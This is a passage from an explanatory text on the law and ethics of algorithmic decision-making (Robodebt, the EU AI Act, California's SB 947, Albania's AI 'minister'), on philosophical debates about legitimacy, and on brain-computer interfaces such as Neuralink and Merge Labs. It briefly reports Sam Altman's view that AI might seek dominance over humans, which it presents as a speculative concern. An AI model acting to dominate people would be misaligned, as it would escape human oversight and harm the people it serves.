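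The court ruled that the customer must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used and how. A complicated formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because most people could not follow either. Telling her to what extent different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

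Dun & Bradstreet can therefore explain its assessment through the kind of repeated testing that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, without making its whole model understandable. Such an explanation would also have helped against Robodebt. If the agency had told the woman in the example that she would have owed nothing with lower wages before she lost her job, she would have seen that something was wrong, because those wages had nothing to do with her benefit.

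### Oversight required by law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI for assessing credit, choosing job applicants and deciding who is entitled to public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard that output and stop the system. Developers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, though a radiologist who knows about the bias may still give in to it.

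Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation if a high-risk system's output led to a decision that she believes has harmed her health, safety or basic rights. The organisation that made the decision must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the right applies even when a human made the decision with the system's help.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which gave companies and governments more time to prepare. Article 14 will now apply to uses such as credit scoring only from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products such as medical devices only from 2 August 2028. Article 86 concerns the same kinds of high-risk use, so it will probably do little for applicants before the end of 2027 either.

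The Act would probably not have covered Robodebt, because it is not meant for programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people, and averaging is such a rule. The self-learning Dutch model, by contrast, would clearly be high-risk AI. Lawmakers who regulate AI because it is hard to understand can therefore miss simple programs that do just as much damage. The GDPR doesn't have this gap, because it covers automated decisions of every kind.

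### Fired by software

Employers use algorithms to assign shifts, measure output and decide whom to discipline. In an OECD survey cited in ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026), 90% of American managers said they had at least one such tool, compared with 79% in Europe and 40% in Japan.

The EU started with people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Its Platform Work Directive, which member states must put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask for an explanation, and the company must give written reasons for serious decisions. They can also demand a review, to which the company must reply within two weeks. These rights also cover couriers who are legally self-employed.

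California followed in September 2026 with a law for employees, SB 947. Its text, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), works in steps:

1. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone.
2. If it relies primarily on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision.
3. If she cannot, or if she finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.
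4. If the employer goes ahead, it must tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person checked the result. The employee can then ask for a description of the data about her that the system used.

The law takes effect on 1 July 2027. Once it is clear in a legal proceeding that an employer used such a system to discipline someone, the employer must prove that it followed the rules or did not rely primarily on the output, whereas Robodebt put the burden of proof on the person accused.

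The law's effect will depend on two phrases. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) points out that the law doesn't define the first, "primarily relies". The second allows a reviewer to corroborate a decision with the data behind the output "or other relevant corroborating or supporting information". National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of a program that reads timecards and reports that an employee is often absent. A reviewer who opens the employee's file may discover that she was on legally protected leave. But the law seems to allow the reviewer to check nothing but the timecards, which will confirm every absence. In the same way, an Australian official could have "corroborated" a Robodebt debt by averaging the same tax data again.

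SB 947 is also narrower than its supporters first wanted. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill in 2025 because he thought it would burden businesses that used "even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, 2025). That bill would have covered hiring, promotion and job assignments, as well as independent contractors (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, 2026). Unless he counts as an employee, a Californian driver whose app locks him out is therefore likely to have less protection under SB 947 than a driver in Paris under the EU directive. The penalty is $500 per violation, although courts can add damages.

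### A minister without powers

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI system with the face and voice of an actor in traditional dress, as the world's first virtual minister. He promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible". Diella had started as an assistant that helped people find public services on the government's website.

Diella was not on the official list of ministers. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reported that the president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, and found no evidence that Diella had any real part in decisions. Five months later it was still a chatbot, according to Shehu's *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (2026). By then the actor, Anila Bisha, was suing the government for €1 million. She said she had agreed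 to lend her face and voice to a website assistant, not to a minister.

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the decrees behind the appointment. In October 2026 the court refused, mainly because the decrees concerned only the prime minister and created no general rules, so it could not review them in this kind of case. But its reasons, published in November, hardly supported the idea of an AI minister. The court described Diella as a data-processing platform with no legal personality and no ability to act independently, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). It held that technology cannot create, extend, transfer or replace the powers that the constitution and the law give to officials. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) summarises the ruling as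 leaving responsibility for anything done with AI with the official who holds the legal power. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that two judges dissented and would have struck down the decrees as unconstitutional.

The United Arab Emirates made a more modest claim for its own system. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a "National AI System" would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. Earlier that year the government had announced plans to use AI to help draft and review laws. An adviser has no legal power to decide, but it has a good deal of influence if ministers nearly always follow its advice. The cabinet meets in private, so outsiders cannot easily tell how often ministers follow the system's advice.

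The title of minister is therefore a poor guide to an algorithm's power. The Dutch risk model had no title, yet it helped to ruin thousands of families. In Albania, the system to watch is the one for public purchasing that the government presented in November 2026, in which AI will analyse risks and prepare documents, according to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*. If officials routinely reject bidders whom the software marks as risky, the software will in effect decide who gets public contracts, and whoever runs it will have a new way to favour their friends. Such favouritism is a real concern in Albania, where in December 2025 a special court ordered measures including house arrest against senior officials of the agency that runs Diella, in an investigation into suspected corruption.

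Rama has promised that losing bidders will be able to check every page of the process by hand, as Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports. If he keeps this promise, a construction company that has lost a large contract will have the money and the motive to look for mistakes, whereas most people who received a Robodebt letter had the motive but not the money.

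## Whether rule by an algorithm nobody understands can be legitimate

Robodebt and the Dutch risk model are easy to condemn because they harmed people who had done nothing wrong. An algorithm that decided well would be harder to fault. Suppose a government lets a program decide who gets disability benefits. The program makes fewer mistakes than the officials it replaced and treats no group worse than another, but nobody, including the people who built it, can explain its decisions. Does a woman whose claim it correctly refuses have any reason to complain?

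### Results and procedures

A program, like any other decision procedure, must be legitimate to rightfully exercise authority over people. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critics of automated decisions often appeal to legitimacy without engaging with political philosophers' work on it.

On an instrumental account, a procedure is legitimate because of its results, such as less crime or better health, so the woman has no complaint if the program does better than any alternative. On a procedural account, people often can't know in advance what the ideal result would be, so the procedure needs merits apart from its results. For example, it should let those affected understand what is going on and contribute to the decision. The program doesn't allow this, however good its results are.

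A mixed account of legitimacy counts both results and procedures. The philosopher John Danaher defends one in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), because he thinks considering only one of the two has odd consequences. If only results mattered, a court could mistreat witnesses whenever this led to more accurate verdicts. If only the procedure mattered, one could defend a process that treated everybody with respect even if it predictably ended in disaster. But under a mixed account, someone has to decide how much accuracy is worth how much participation, and Danaher doesn't say how to weigh them.

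### Estlund's experts and Danaher's algorithms

Danaher modelled his argument on one about epistocracy, or rule by those who know more. The philosopher David Estlund used that argument to show where a concern with results alone can lead:

1. There are standards, independent of the procedure, for judging public decisions.
2. In any society, some people know better than others which decisions meet those standards.
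3. If so, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people have all or most of the authority.
4. Decision-making is therefore more likely to be legitimate if an elite is in charge.

Estlund rejected the conclusion because he thought rulers must be able to justify their procedures with reasons other people can understand. Knowing more doesn't guarantee this, since experts may know more than they can put into words, or may be unable to make their reasons clear to anyone else.

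The elite need not be a fixed class of clever people. As the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen pointed out, a group may know better only about certain decisions, only for a while, or only as a group. If 101 people are each right 55% of the time and judge independently, the majority will be right about 84% of the time, although no member is better than the others. Danaher took the next step and applied the idea to algorithms, which governments may also prefer because they seem to get closer to the right answer. His own argument has three steps:

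1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and to understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
3. This reliance is therefore a threat to legitimacy.

His example is an Amazon warehouse. Warehouses traditionally keep similar things together, so that anyone who knows the scheme can find a book. In this one, every item gets a barcode and a program assigns it to any shelf with room, so a kettle may end up next to a novel. When an order comes in, the program plots a route for the worker who collects the items. The workers know the system is meant to reduce waste and move stock faster, but they could not find anything without it.

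The warehouse example shows dependence more clearly than incomprehension. "Put it wherever there is room" is a simpler rule than most library catalogues follow, but the workers would have too much to remember. Danaher grants that the warehouse system is not completely opaque. He fears that governments will start with programs that are about as easy to follow as this one and gradually move to programs that no human could follow.

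Danaher thinks citizens, unlike the workers, need to know more than what a system is for, because a state that respects its citizens as equals must let them examine and criticise the factors behind its decisions. They don't need every detail. But it isn't enough to tell them that a program picks out the people most likely to be evading tax, even if some taxpayers might be content with that. He doubts that designers will often provide this much information, given commercial and official secrecy, machine learning, and the habit of building new programs on top of old ones.

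In the first step of his argument, Danaher says that legitimate procedures "must" allow participation and understanding. Taken literally, this means the disability program would be illegitimate however many mistakes it prevented. But on the mixed account he prefers, greater accuracy could make up for the loss of participation and understanding, and he ends by saying that people may have to decide whether they can live with the trade-off. His argument therefore supports the weaker conclusion that the program lacks something valuable, though it might still be the best system available.

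### The price of refusing, and four alternatives

The writer Evgeny Morozov has urged citizens to resist such systems, and even to sabotage them. Danaher doubts that this would work, because data-gathering technology is everywhere and people hardly notice it. He also thinks resistance would do some moral harm, because it would mean losing the systems' benefits. Programs that find suspicious patterns in financial records can help understaffed tax offices fund public services, and in some fields algorithms predict better than human experts do.

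Refusing algorithms could also make procedures less fair. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argued that automation can protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias. He suggested that some of the unease about algorithms comes from a privileged majority that expects human officials to be biased in its favour. Danaher does not endorse this argument, since programmers can build bias into an algorithm, and the Dutch tax authority's model shows how a program can learn bias from data. But bias in a program is a reason to repair it or replace it, possibly with another program.

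Danaher therefore looks for ways to keep the algorithms and still let people take part. He considers four:

1. People review the algorithms' decisions.
2. Drugs or implants enhance human cognition.
3. Citizens use monitoring technology of their own.
4. People form partnerships with algorithms, which may be separate assistants or part of their bodies.

Enhancement and partnership would change what people can understand, whereas human review and citizens' monitoring would leave their minds as they are.

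A 1995 EU directive, the forerunner of Article 22 of the GDPR, already provided for human review. Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz have proposed a fuller version, in which people learn that an algorithm has singled them out, see the evidence and the logic, and can appeal to an impartial judge. Danaher objects that a reviewer has nothing to review if nobody can interpret the algorithm. If only specialists can interpret it, ordinary citizens and judges will have to take their word for what it does. Review would then replace rule by algorithm with rule by experts, which Estlund objected to.

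In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk writes that government officials often don't understand the systems they use, so they hire outside specialists, who may work for the company that designed the system. These specialists have interests of their own, and they decide what to explain and what to simplify.

Still, advising a court is different from ruling. Each side in a trial can call its own expert, and a judge learns from hearing them contradict each other even if she could not have found the flaw herself. The objection is strongest where only one company's staff can explain a system, or where the person challenging it cannot afford an expert. Governments can address both problems by giving independent auditors access to the system and paying for that person's expert.

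Steve Mann proposes that citizens monitor the authorities, which he calls sousveillance, or watching from below. People who record their own dealings with the authorities can support their complaints with documents and not merely their word. Danaher answers that a recording device collects data but does not explain anything, so a citizen who records a decision made by a complex algorithm still won't understand the decision.

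He is right about understanding, but people can make some complaints without it. A woman could have defeated a Robodebt claim with a complete record of her fortnightly pay. Such a record would have helped a Dutch parent much less, because the tax authority gave her no reasons. People could also pool their records to look for patterns across many refusals, without knowing how the program works.

### Whether a program can owe anyone reasons

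Danaher's critics mostly attack the claim that people must be able to understand how they are governed. Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, agrees that opacity can make government illegitimate, but only through its consequences, when it violates the public's rights or rulers' obligations. For instance, an official who hides the reason for a refusal may deprive the applicant of a fair appeal. Volkov argues that algorithms do not seem to be subject to such obligations in the relevant sense, so the standards that philosophers developed for human rulers apply to them with less force. He concludes only that anyone who thinks algorithms may not rule needs a new argument.

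The first part of this argument is persuasive. Few citizens know how the computers that time their traffic lights work, and this harms nobody's rights. The second part overlooks the people who put an algorithm in charge. A minister who awarded benefits by drawing names from a hat would still owe people an explanation. Albania's Constitutional Court reasoned similarly when it held that technology cannot take over an official's legal powers.

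Volkov's point has more force if no such official is left, as with a system that has run for generations and that nobody can switch off. Such a system might not wrong the people it governs, any more than a drought wrongs farmers. But a government that claims authority claims that people have a duty to obey it, and nobody has such a duty to a drought. So even an accurate, fair and opaque system that violated nobody's rights would still need some positive ground for its authority.

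### Opaque officials

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) objects that critics hold algorithms to a standard people don't meet. A loan officer may make up her mind in the first few seconds because an applicant is well dressed, then sincerely give a different reason. Nobody asks a judge to describe the processes in her brain. Human reasons are meant to justify an action, and a few sentences are usually enough.

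Zerilli and colleagues think it is a mistake to insist on seeing an algorithm's inner workings. They criticise a House of Lords committee that in 2018 wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent AI in areas such as law and medicine, even if it was less accurate. They do support a right to the kind of explanation an official would give, a less demanding standard that a wholly opaque ruler would still fail.

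Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the double standard objection to two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and the second is that, if so, it is a mistake to want AI to be more transparent. The second premise is doubtful. If a bank's officers and its software are equally inscrutable, its customers may reasonably demand more transparency from both. Günther and Kasirzadeh go further in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, arguing that algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than humans in two kinds of situation.

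Scale is one reason to treat them differently. Suppose that a loan officer at each of five banks wrongly turns down one good applicant in ten, each because of quirks of her own. The chance that all five turn down the same good applicant is

$0.1^5 = 0.00001$

or one in 100,000. If all five banks use the same program, and it makes just as many mistakes, the chance is one in ten. The program is as accurate as the officers and no harder to understand, but an applicant it misjudges has nowhere else to go.

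A shared program also gives power to whoever designs it. The philosopher Seth Lazar gives an example in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022). Courts in many parts of the United States use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, to help decide whom to detain before trial. The head of the company that makes COMPAS could influence decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling the engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. Previously, only legislatures and higher courts could have such wide influence.

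### Medicines, rents and ministries

People already depend on many things they don't understand. Patients take drugs without knowing the chemistry, tenants pay rents that nobody can fully explain, and few citizens know how a ministry makes its decisions. If this is acceptable, rule by an opaque algorithm might be too. Danaher replies that relying on experts is a compromise, not something to cherish, and that data-mining may widen the gap between experts and everyone else.

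Lazar has a better reply to the comparison with medicine. He accepts that most people would choose a more effective treatment that doctors cannot explain over a less effective one that they can. But clinical trials can show that the treatment works, patients usually have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients both want the patient to get better. Governments and companies that use algorithms often cannot offer any of these assurances. When a judge detains a man because a program predicts that he will be arrested again, nobody finds out whether he would have been. A court could test the prediction only by releasing people the program had rated dangerous.

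This is also a problem for the instrumental account. Under that account, an opaque ruler can be legitimate if it gets good results, but somebody has to know that the results are good. For disability benefits, doctors could check by re-examining a sample of applicants, if they agree on what counts as being unable to work. For detention before trial, there may be no way to check whether the algorithm is accurate about the people who are detained, to whom its accuracy matters most.

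Rents don't fit Lazar's explanation so well, since landlords and tenants want opposite things. But in a competitive market no single landlord sets the general level of rents, and a tenant can look for another flat. A ministry is more like an algorithm, because nobody can choose a different one, but it usually keeps a file that a court can ask to see. Dependence is tolerable in these cases because people can test what they depend on, avoid it or call someone to account. An algorithm could be just as tolerable if people could do the same with it.

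### Lazar's duty to explain

Lazar asks of any use of power whether its purpose is justified, whether those who hold it follow proper procedures, and whether they have the right to hold it. The disability program may pass the first test, but making good decisions is not enough to pass the other two. Lazar argues that a people has reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator, because he is a dictator. In his view, the right to govern comes from the people through democratic processes.

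From this Lazar derives a publicity requirement, under which any reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether those in power have a right to it and are using it properly. He imagines a town that uses a computer to choose 100 residents at random as special litter constables. The computer notifies them in secret, and nobody keeps a record. The next day, one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some litter she didn't drop. Lazar thinks the town has failed to give this man authority, and that he has given her no reason to obey, because he cannot show that he is a constable.

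He also compares a community that relies on models nobody understands to a man who makes every decision by his horoscope. Even if the man's life goes well by luck, he directs it less than someone who makes the same choices and knows why they are right.

The people who use a system to govern have the duty to explain its decisions, whether or not the system itself can have duties. Lazar thinks they owe explanations mainly to the whole political community, not just to the person a decision affects. They must be able to explain any decision when asked, but they don't have to explain each one as they make it. Citizens don't need a full technical account of the model, but they do need to know which rules the system applies, what data it learned from, whether it treats like cases alike, whether a tiny change in the data would have reversed the result, and who authorised the system. If publishing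 the explanation would do harm, as with military systems, elected representatives can receive it in private.

This also answers Zerilli and colleagues, since an official can say which procedure she followed and what evidence she used without knowing how her brain works. Lazar thinks organisations that use algorithms could already meet most of these demands.

A wholly opaque ruler would fail Lazar's test, even if it never made a mistake. He allows an exception if opacity is necessary for some extremely valuable goal, and he treats legitimacy as a matter of degree. An opaque model inside an open institution could therefore be partly legitimate. A government could publish the training data and test results and name the minister responsible, even if the model's reasons for a particular refusal remained unclear. This would meet most of Lazar's demands, but not his demand that citizens know whether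 the system decides for the right reasons.

Pamuk thinks explanations of single decisions can even increase the state's power. Child protection agencies already use algorithms to estimate the risk that a child will come to harm at home. Suppose such an agency told parents what they would have to change to get their child back, such as giving up alcohol or moving house. The parents would have a better chance of getting their child back, but they would have to obey instructions they could neither question nor understand. If Pamuk is right, such explanations help people satisfy the system but not challenge it, though the EU's Court of Justice has suggested they may be enough.

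She wants governments to justify the system as a whole: why they set it up, what goals they gave it, and who gains and who loses. Her example is a US State Department policy, announced in March 2025, of using an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups. Within about six weeks, 1,400 visas had reportedly been revoked. The students did not see the evidence against them, and the government did not explain how it used the tool. A list of the phrases the tool treats as suspicious would have given them some information, but it would not have settled whether the government should search students' posts at all, which the public can debate without understanding the model.

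### A kind master

Republican political philosophers (unrelated to the American party) define freedom as the absence of domination. Their standard example is a slave with a kind master, who may never hurt him. The slave is still unfree because he depends on the master's goodwill and has no way to challenge the master. On this view, power is domination when the people subject to it cannot contest it. *Freedom in the Digital Age* (Maas, 2025) applies this ideal to the design of digital technology.

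Republican political theorists would reject a ruler that nobody can contest, however accurate and fair its decisions, because it is like a kind master. People governed by a program depend on the goodwill of those who can change it, even though the program itself has no will and cannot turn cruel on a whim.

Lazar prefers to define liberty as protection from wrongful interference and from the risk of it. He thinks removing every possibility of domination is neither achievable nor desirable, and that the republican ideal lumps together liberty, equality and collective self-government. In practice, his view is still close to the republican one, since he too requires that people be able to challenge decisions and replace those in power.

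Being able to contest a decision is different from being able to understand it. Robodebt was easy to understand but hard to contest. The woman whose disability claim the program refused could contest the decision without understanding it, if she had the right to have a panel of people decide her case from the start.

Such a right leads to more mistakes if the program really is more accurate than people. Suppose 98% of its refusals are correct and the panel decides 90% of cases correctly. If 100 refused applicants appeal, 98 were rightly refused and 2 wrongly. On average, the panel will correct 1.8 of the mistakes and make 9.8 new ones by granting benefits to people who don't qualify. An instrumentalist would probably abolish the panel. A republican could reply that wrongly paying ten people is better than being at a program's mercy. That reply is less convincing where a wrong reversal is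 dangerous, as in deciding which drivers are fit to hold a licence.

People inside government contest decisions too. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that a liberal state needs officials who disagree with each other and resist. The framers of the US Constitution relied on such friction to prevent tyranny, but they did not have to plan for algorithms. *Erasing Agonism* (2026) argues that government by algorithm suppresses contestation even more than the sovereign in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, whom subjects must obey in almost everything. Human officials do not always resist, as Robodebt showed. But they can refuse an order or tell a journalist about it, and a program that replaces them will do neither unless somebody designs it to.

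A right to a fresh decision also requires people competent to make one. To preserve that right, a government would have to keep training and paying people to assess disability claims, even if the program did the job better every year.

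## Joining brains to computers: what exists and what limits it

Two of the remedies Danaher considered, enhancing human cognition and forming partnerships with algorithms, would change people rather than the systems that govern them. Supporters of merging with AI hope it would let people keep up. The most direct way to merge would be through a brain-computer interface, a device that connects the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals to it. Such devices already let some paralysed people type, play chess or speak through a computer.

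### Kurzweil, Musk and Altman

The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that people would merge with machine intelligence, and that this would transform human life by 2045. He kept the date in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He expected tiny robots in the brain to connect its outer layer, the neocortex, to computers in the cloud during the 2030s, but no such robots exist yet.

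Kurzweil mainly sees merging as a way for people to become more intelligent, while Elon Musk presents it as a defence. Musk founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016 because he thinks people have a "bandwidth problem". *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) quotes his explanation: "You just can't communicate through your fingers. It's just too slow." He hopes a faster connection would let people live in symbiosis with AI.

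In *The Merge* (2017), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that humans had already begun to merge with machines, because phones direct what people do and search engines determine what they think. He expected conflict between any two species that both want to be dominant, so he considered a merge "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, he thought, people might be only a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer's main software.

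Altman's argument depends on people and AI wanting the same things, whereas Musk's depends on a fast connection between them. A fast connection doesn't give two parties the same goals, and people can share goals even if they communicate only by letter. Altman also assumed that AI would want to be dominant. He has since sounded calmer, writing in 2025 that "the merge happens slowly", according to TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*, and in May 2026 that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", according to The Nation (2026).

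### From a chatbot to a new piece of brain

Altman counted electrodes in the brain and a close friendship with a chatbot as forms of merging. The friendship is the loosest form, and many people already consult an assistant all day. Wearables such as glasses and earphones make the link tighter because the assistant can see and hear what the wearer sees and hears, but the two still communicate through the wearer's eyes, ears and voice.

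Non-invasive interfaces read the brain from outside the skull, for example with electrodes on the scalp, so the person doesn't need to speak or use their hands. Each electrode picks up the blurred, combined activity of many neurons, which makes it hard to tell exactly what the person intends. Implants get closer to the neurons but require surgery.

The closest way to join a brain to a computer would be a device that took over part of the brain's own work, such as storing memories. The implants that let people type or speak don't do this. The implant of Neuralink's first user, Noland Arbaugh, only sends signals about the movements he intends to a computer. Any AI he uses runs outside his head, although Ashlee Vance writes in *The Merge*, a LIFE magazine story that shares its title with Altman's essay, that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain".

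### From electrode to command

Arbaugh has been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016. In January 2024 a surgeon removed a circular piece of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. The implant is about the size of a quarter and sends its data wirelessly. It has 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads, according to Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts*.

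Neurons communicate by short electrical pulses called spikes. When Arbaugh tries to move his hand, neurons in his motor cortex still fire, although the signal no longer reaches his muscles. The electrodes detect the spikes nearby, and a program called a decoder translates them into a command. A very simple decoder could calculate the cursor's speed to the right as

$v = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$

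where each $r$ is the number of spikes per second an electrode detects above or below its usual level, and each $w$ is a weight. This is the same kind of weighted sum as in Wiener's checkers program.

Suppose that when a user wants to move the cursor right, one electrode detects 10 more spikes a second than usual and another detects 10 fewer. With weights of 0.5 and −0.5, the cursor moves right at $0.5 \times 10 + (-0.5) \times (-10) = 10$ centimetres a second. The program finds such weights through calibration, in which it records the spikes while the user tries to move the cursor towards known targets. If the second electrode then shifts and stops detecting its neuron, the same intention moves the cursor at only 5 centimetres a second, and the user has to calibrate again.

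Because of such changes, Neuralink's users spent about 55 minutes a week on calibration, according to Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026). In October 2026 the company reported that it had trained programs on more than 50,000 hours of recordings to find patterns that stay stable while individual signals change. Some users now need only 10 minutes a week. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* describes an experiment in which Neuralink transferred a model from one participant to another and kept 99% of its weights unchanged. The transferred model got better results than the second participant's existing decoder. If this works for other pairs, new users may need much less training.

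The hardware has also had problems. Some of Arbaugh's threads pulled back from the brain, and 80% to 85% of his electrodes stopped working properly, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Musk estimated that about 400 of the second user's 1,024 electrodes provided signals. Neuralink says that it got better signals in 18 of the 20 people who followed Arbaugh and that the device has caused no serious adverse events.

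### Ultrasound instead of threads

Electrodes mostly detect the neurons right beside them, and pushing electrodes deeper risks damaging tissue and causing scars that weaken the signal. Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, wants to avoid these problems by using ultrasound. In January 2026 it announced $252 million in funding from OpenAI, Bain Capital, Gabe Newell and others, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*.

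An ultrasound device sends sound waves into the brain and records the echoes. Sumner Norman, another co-founder, says the waves can reach many centimetres deep and still show details a tenth of a millimetre across. But a cube of cortex that wide holds dozens of neurons, and the echoes alone reveal little about which of them are firing. Merge therefore wants to give neurons specially designed proteins that would make their activity visible to ultrasound. Mikhail Shapiro, the co-founder whose laboratory developed much of this technology, compares them to the fluorescent proteins that biologists use to see what cells are doing under a microscope. The device might also use ultrasound to change neurons' activity as well as measure it.

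Part of this already works. Norman and another co-founder, Tyson Aflalo, previously ran a non-profit that used ultrasound chips to image patients' brains at much greater depth than electrodes reach. Getting the proteins into neurons is harder. Merge has not said how it would do this, but Core Memory presumes it would use gene therapy. No existing gene therapy could spread widely enough through the brain, and a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The first device might have to sit beneath the skull, on the membrane around the brain, before a later version could work from outside the head. At its launch, the company had a research plan and some promising methods but no working product, and its co-founder Alex Blania said success would probably take many years.

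### How well current implants work

Neuralink had 12 participants in September 2025 and 21 in January 2026, according to a Reuters report reprinted by Human Progress. By November it had more than 30. That month the US Food and Drug Administration allowed it to start a pivotal trial, the kind of study a company needs before it can ask to sell a device. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, stresses that this is not approval of the implant, which remains experimental.

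Engineers measure cursor control in bits per second. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A common formula for picking targets on a screen is

$B = \dfrac{(c - e)\,\log_2(N - 1)}{t}$

where $N$ is the number of possible targets, $c$ and $e$ are the numbers of correct and wrong selections, and $t$ is the time in seconds. On a grid of 900 squares, each correct selection is worth about 9.8 bits, and each mistake cancels one. In October 2026 Neuralink announced a record of 11.32 bits a second, which on such a grid would mean about 69 correct selections a minute. Its previous record was 10.39. Chip.pl warns against comparing these figures with those of other laboratories, which use different tasks and formulas.

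For people who cannot speak, words per minute matter more. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes two participants who typed by attempting finger movements. A decoder matched each of 30 movements to a key, and a language model corrected the result. Calibration took as few as 30 sentences.

Speech interfaces are faster. They read brain signals while a person tries to speak and turn them into text or a synthetic voice. The table compares the typing study with two speech systems. Its last column shows how many ten-word sentences would have no mistakes if word errors were independent.

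| System | Words a minute | Word errors | Ten-word sentences without a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing by attempted finger movements, 2026 | 22 | 1.6% | 85% |
| Speech, Stanford University, 2023 | 62 | 23.8% | 7% |
| Speech, Neuralink, 2026 | 75 | 5.8% | 55% |

Neuralink's result of 75 words a minute comes from one person with the nerve disease ALS in their first week of use. 老孙去也 (2026) points out in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* that the company has not published a full paper, so outsiders don't know whether that speed is an average or a peak, or whether the participant chose the words freely. A team at the University of California, San Francisco, reached 78 words a minute in 2023. Neuralink is aiming for 140, about the speed of conversation.

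The best evidence that such a system can work in daily life comes from the University of California, Davis. In June 2026 its researchers reported that a man with ALS had used their speech interface at home for 19 months. He used it for more than 3,800 hours, about six and a half hours a day, and produced over 180,000 sentences. He talked to his family, joined video meetings and kept a full-time job. Relatives learned to connect the device, so he no longer had to wait for a researcher to visit. In tests with set sentences, the system got 99.2% of words right.

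### Restoring and exceeding

All these people had lost the ability to move or speak. Before his implant, Arbaugh operated a screen with a stick in his mouth, so even mediocre cursor control was a large improvement. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026) finds the case for AI in such devices strongest for medically supervised systems, and leaves out consumer gadgets and speculative enhancement. Norman of Merge Labs thinks restoring and augmenting abilities "live on a continuum", because technology that restores a lost ability can later give other people a new one.

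The cursor record is the closest a Neuralink participant has come to exceeding normal ability. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), the company says that 11.32 bits a second is better than most able-bodied people manage, and puts the average for someone with a mouse at 8 to 10. ETV Bharat (2026) notes that nobody has independently verified the comparison. It also sets a practised participant's best score against an average. A fairer comparison would be with a healthy person who had practised the same task with a mouse for months.

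Even if the record stands, it shows a paralysed person beating ordinary mouse users at one task. None of these results shows a healthy person doing more with an implant than with hands and voice. By Neuralink's own figures, a healthy user would need brain surgery to gain one to three bits a second.

### Ten bits a second

Musk expects far larger gains. In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Elon Musk*), he spoke of reaching 100 bits a second, then 1,000, and perhaps a megabit within five years. A megabit, or a million bits, a second would be about 88,000 times the current record. In October 2026 he predicted only that the implant would beat the fastest human speech and typing within a few years.

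These forecasts assume that people think much faster than they can speak or type. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister argue against this, estimating that human behaviour and thought run at about 10 bits a second, although the senses take in about a billion. If they are right, the limit is in the brain, and a faster connection to a computer would not remove it.

One of their examples is a skilled typist who copies a text at 120 words a minute, or two words a second. At five characters a word, that is ten keystrokes a second. A keyboard with 32 keys might seem to give five bits per keystroke, since $2^5 = 32$. But English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. After a "q", for instance, a "u" tells the reader almost nothing new. The typist's rate is therefore

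$2 \times 5 \times 1 = 10$ bits a second

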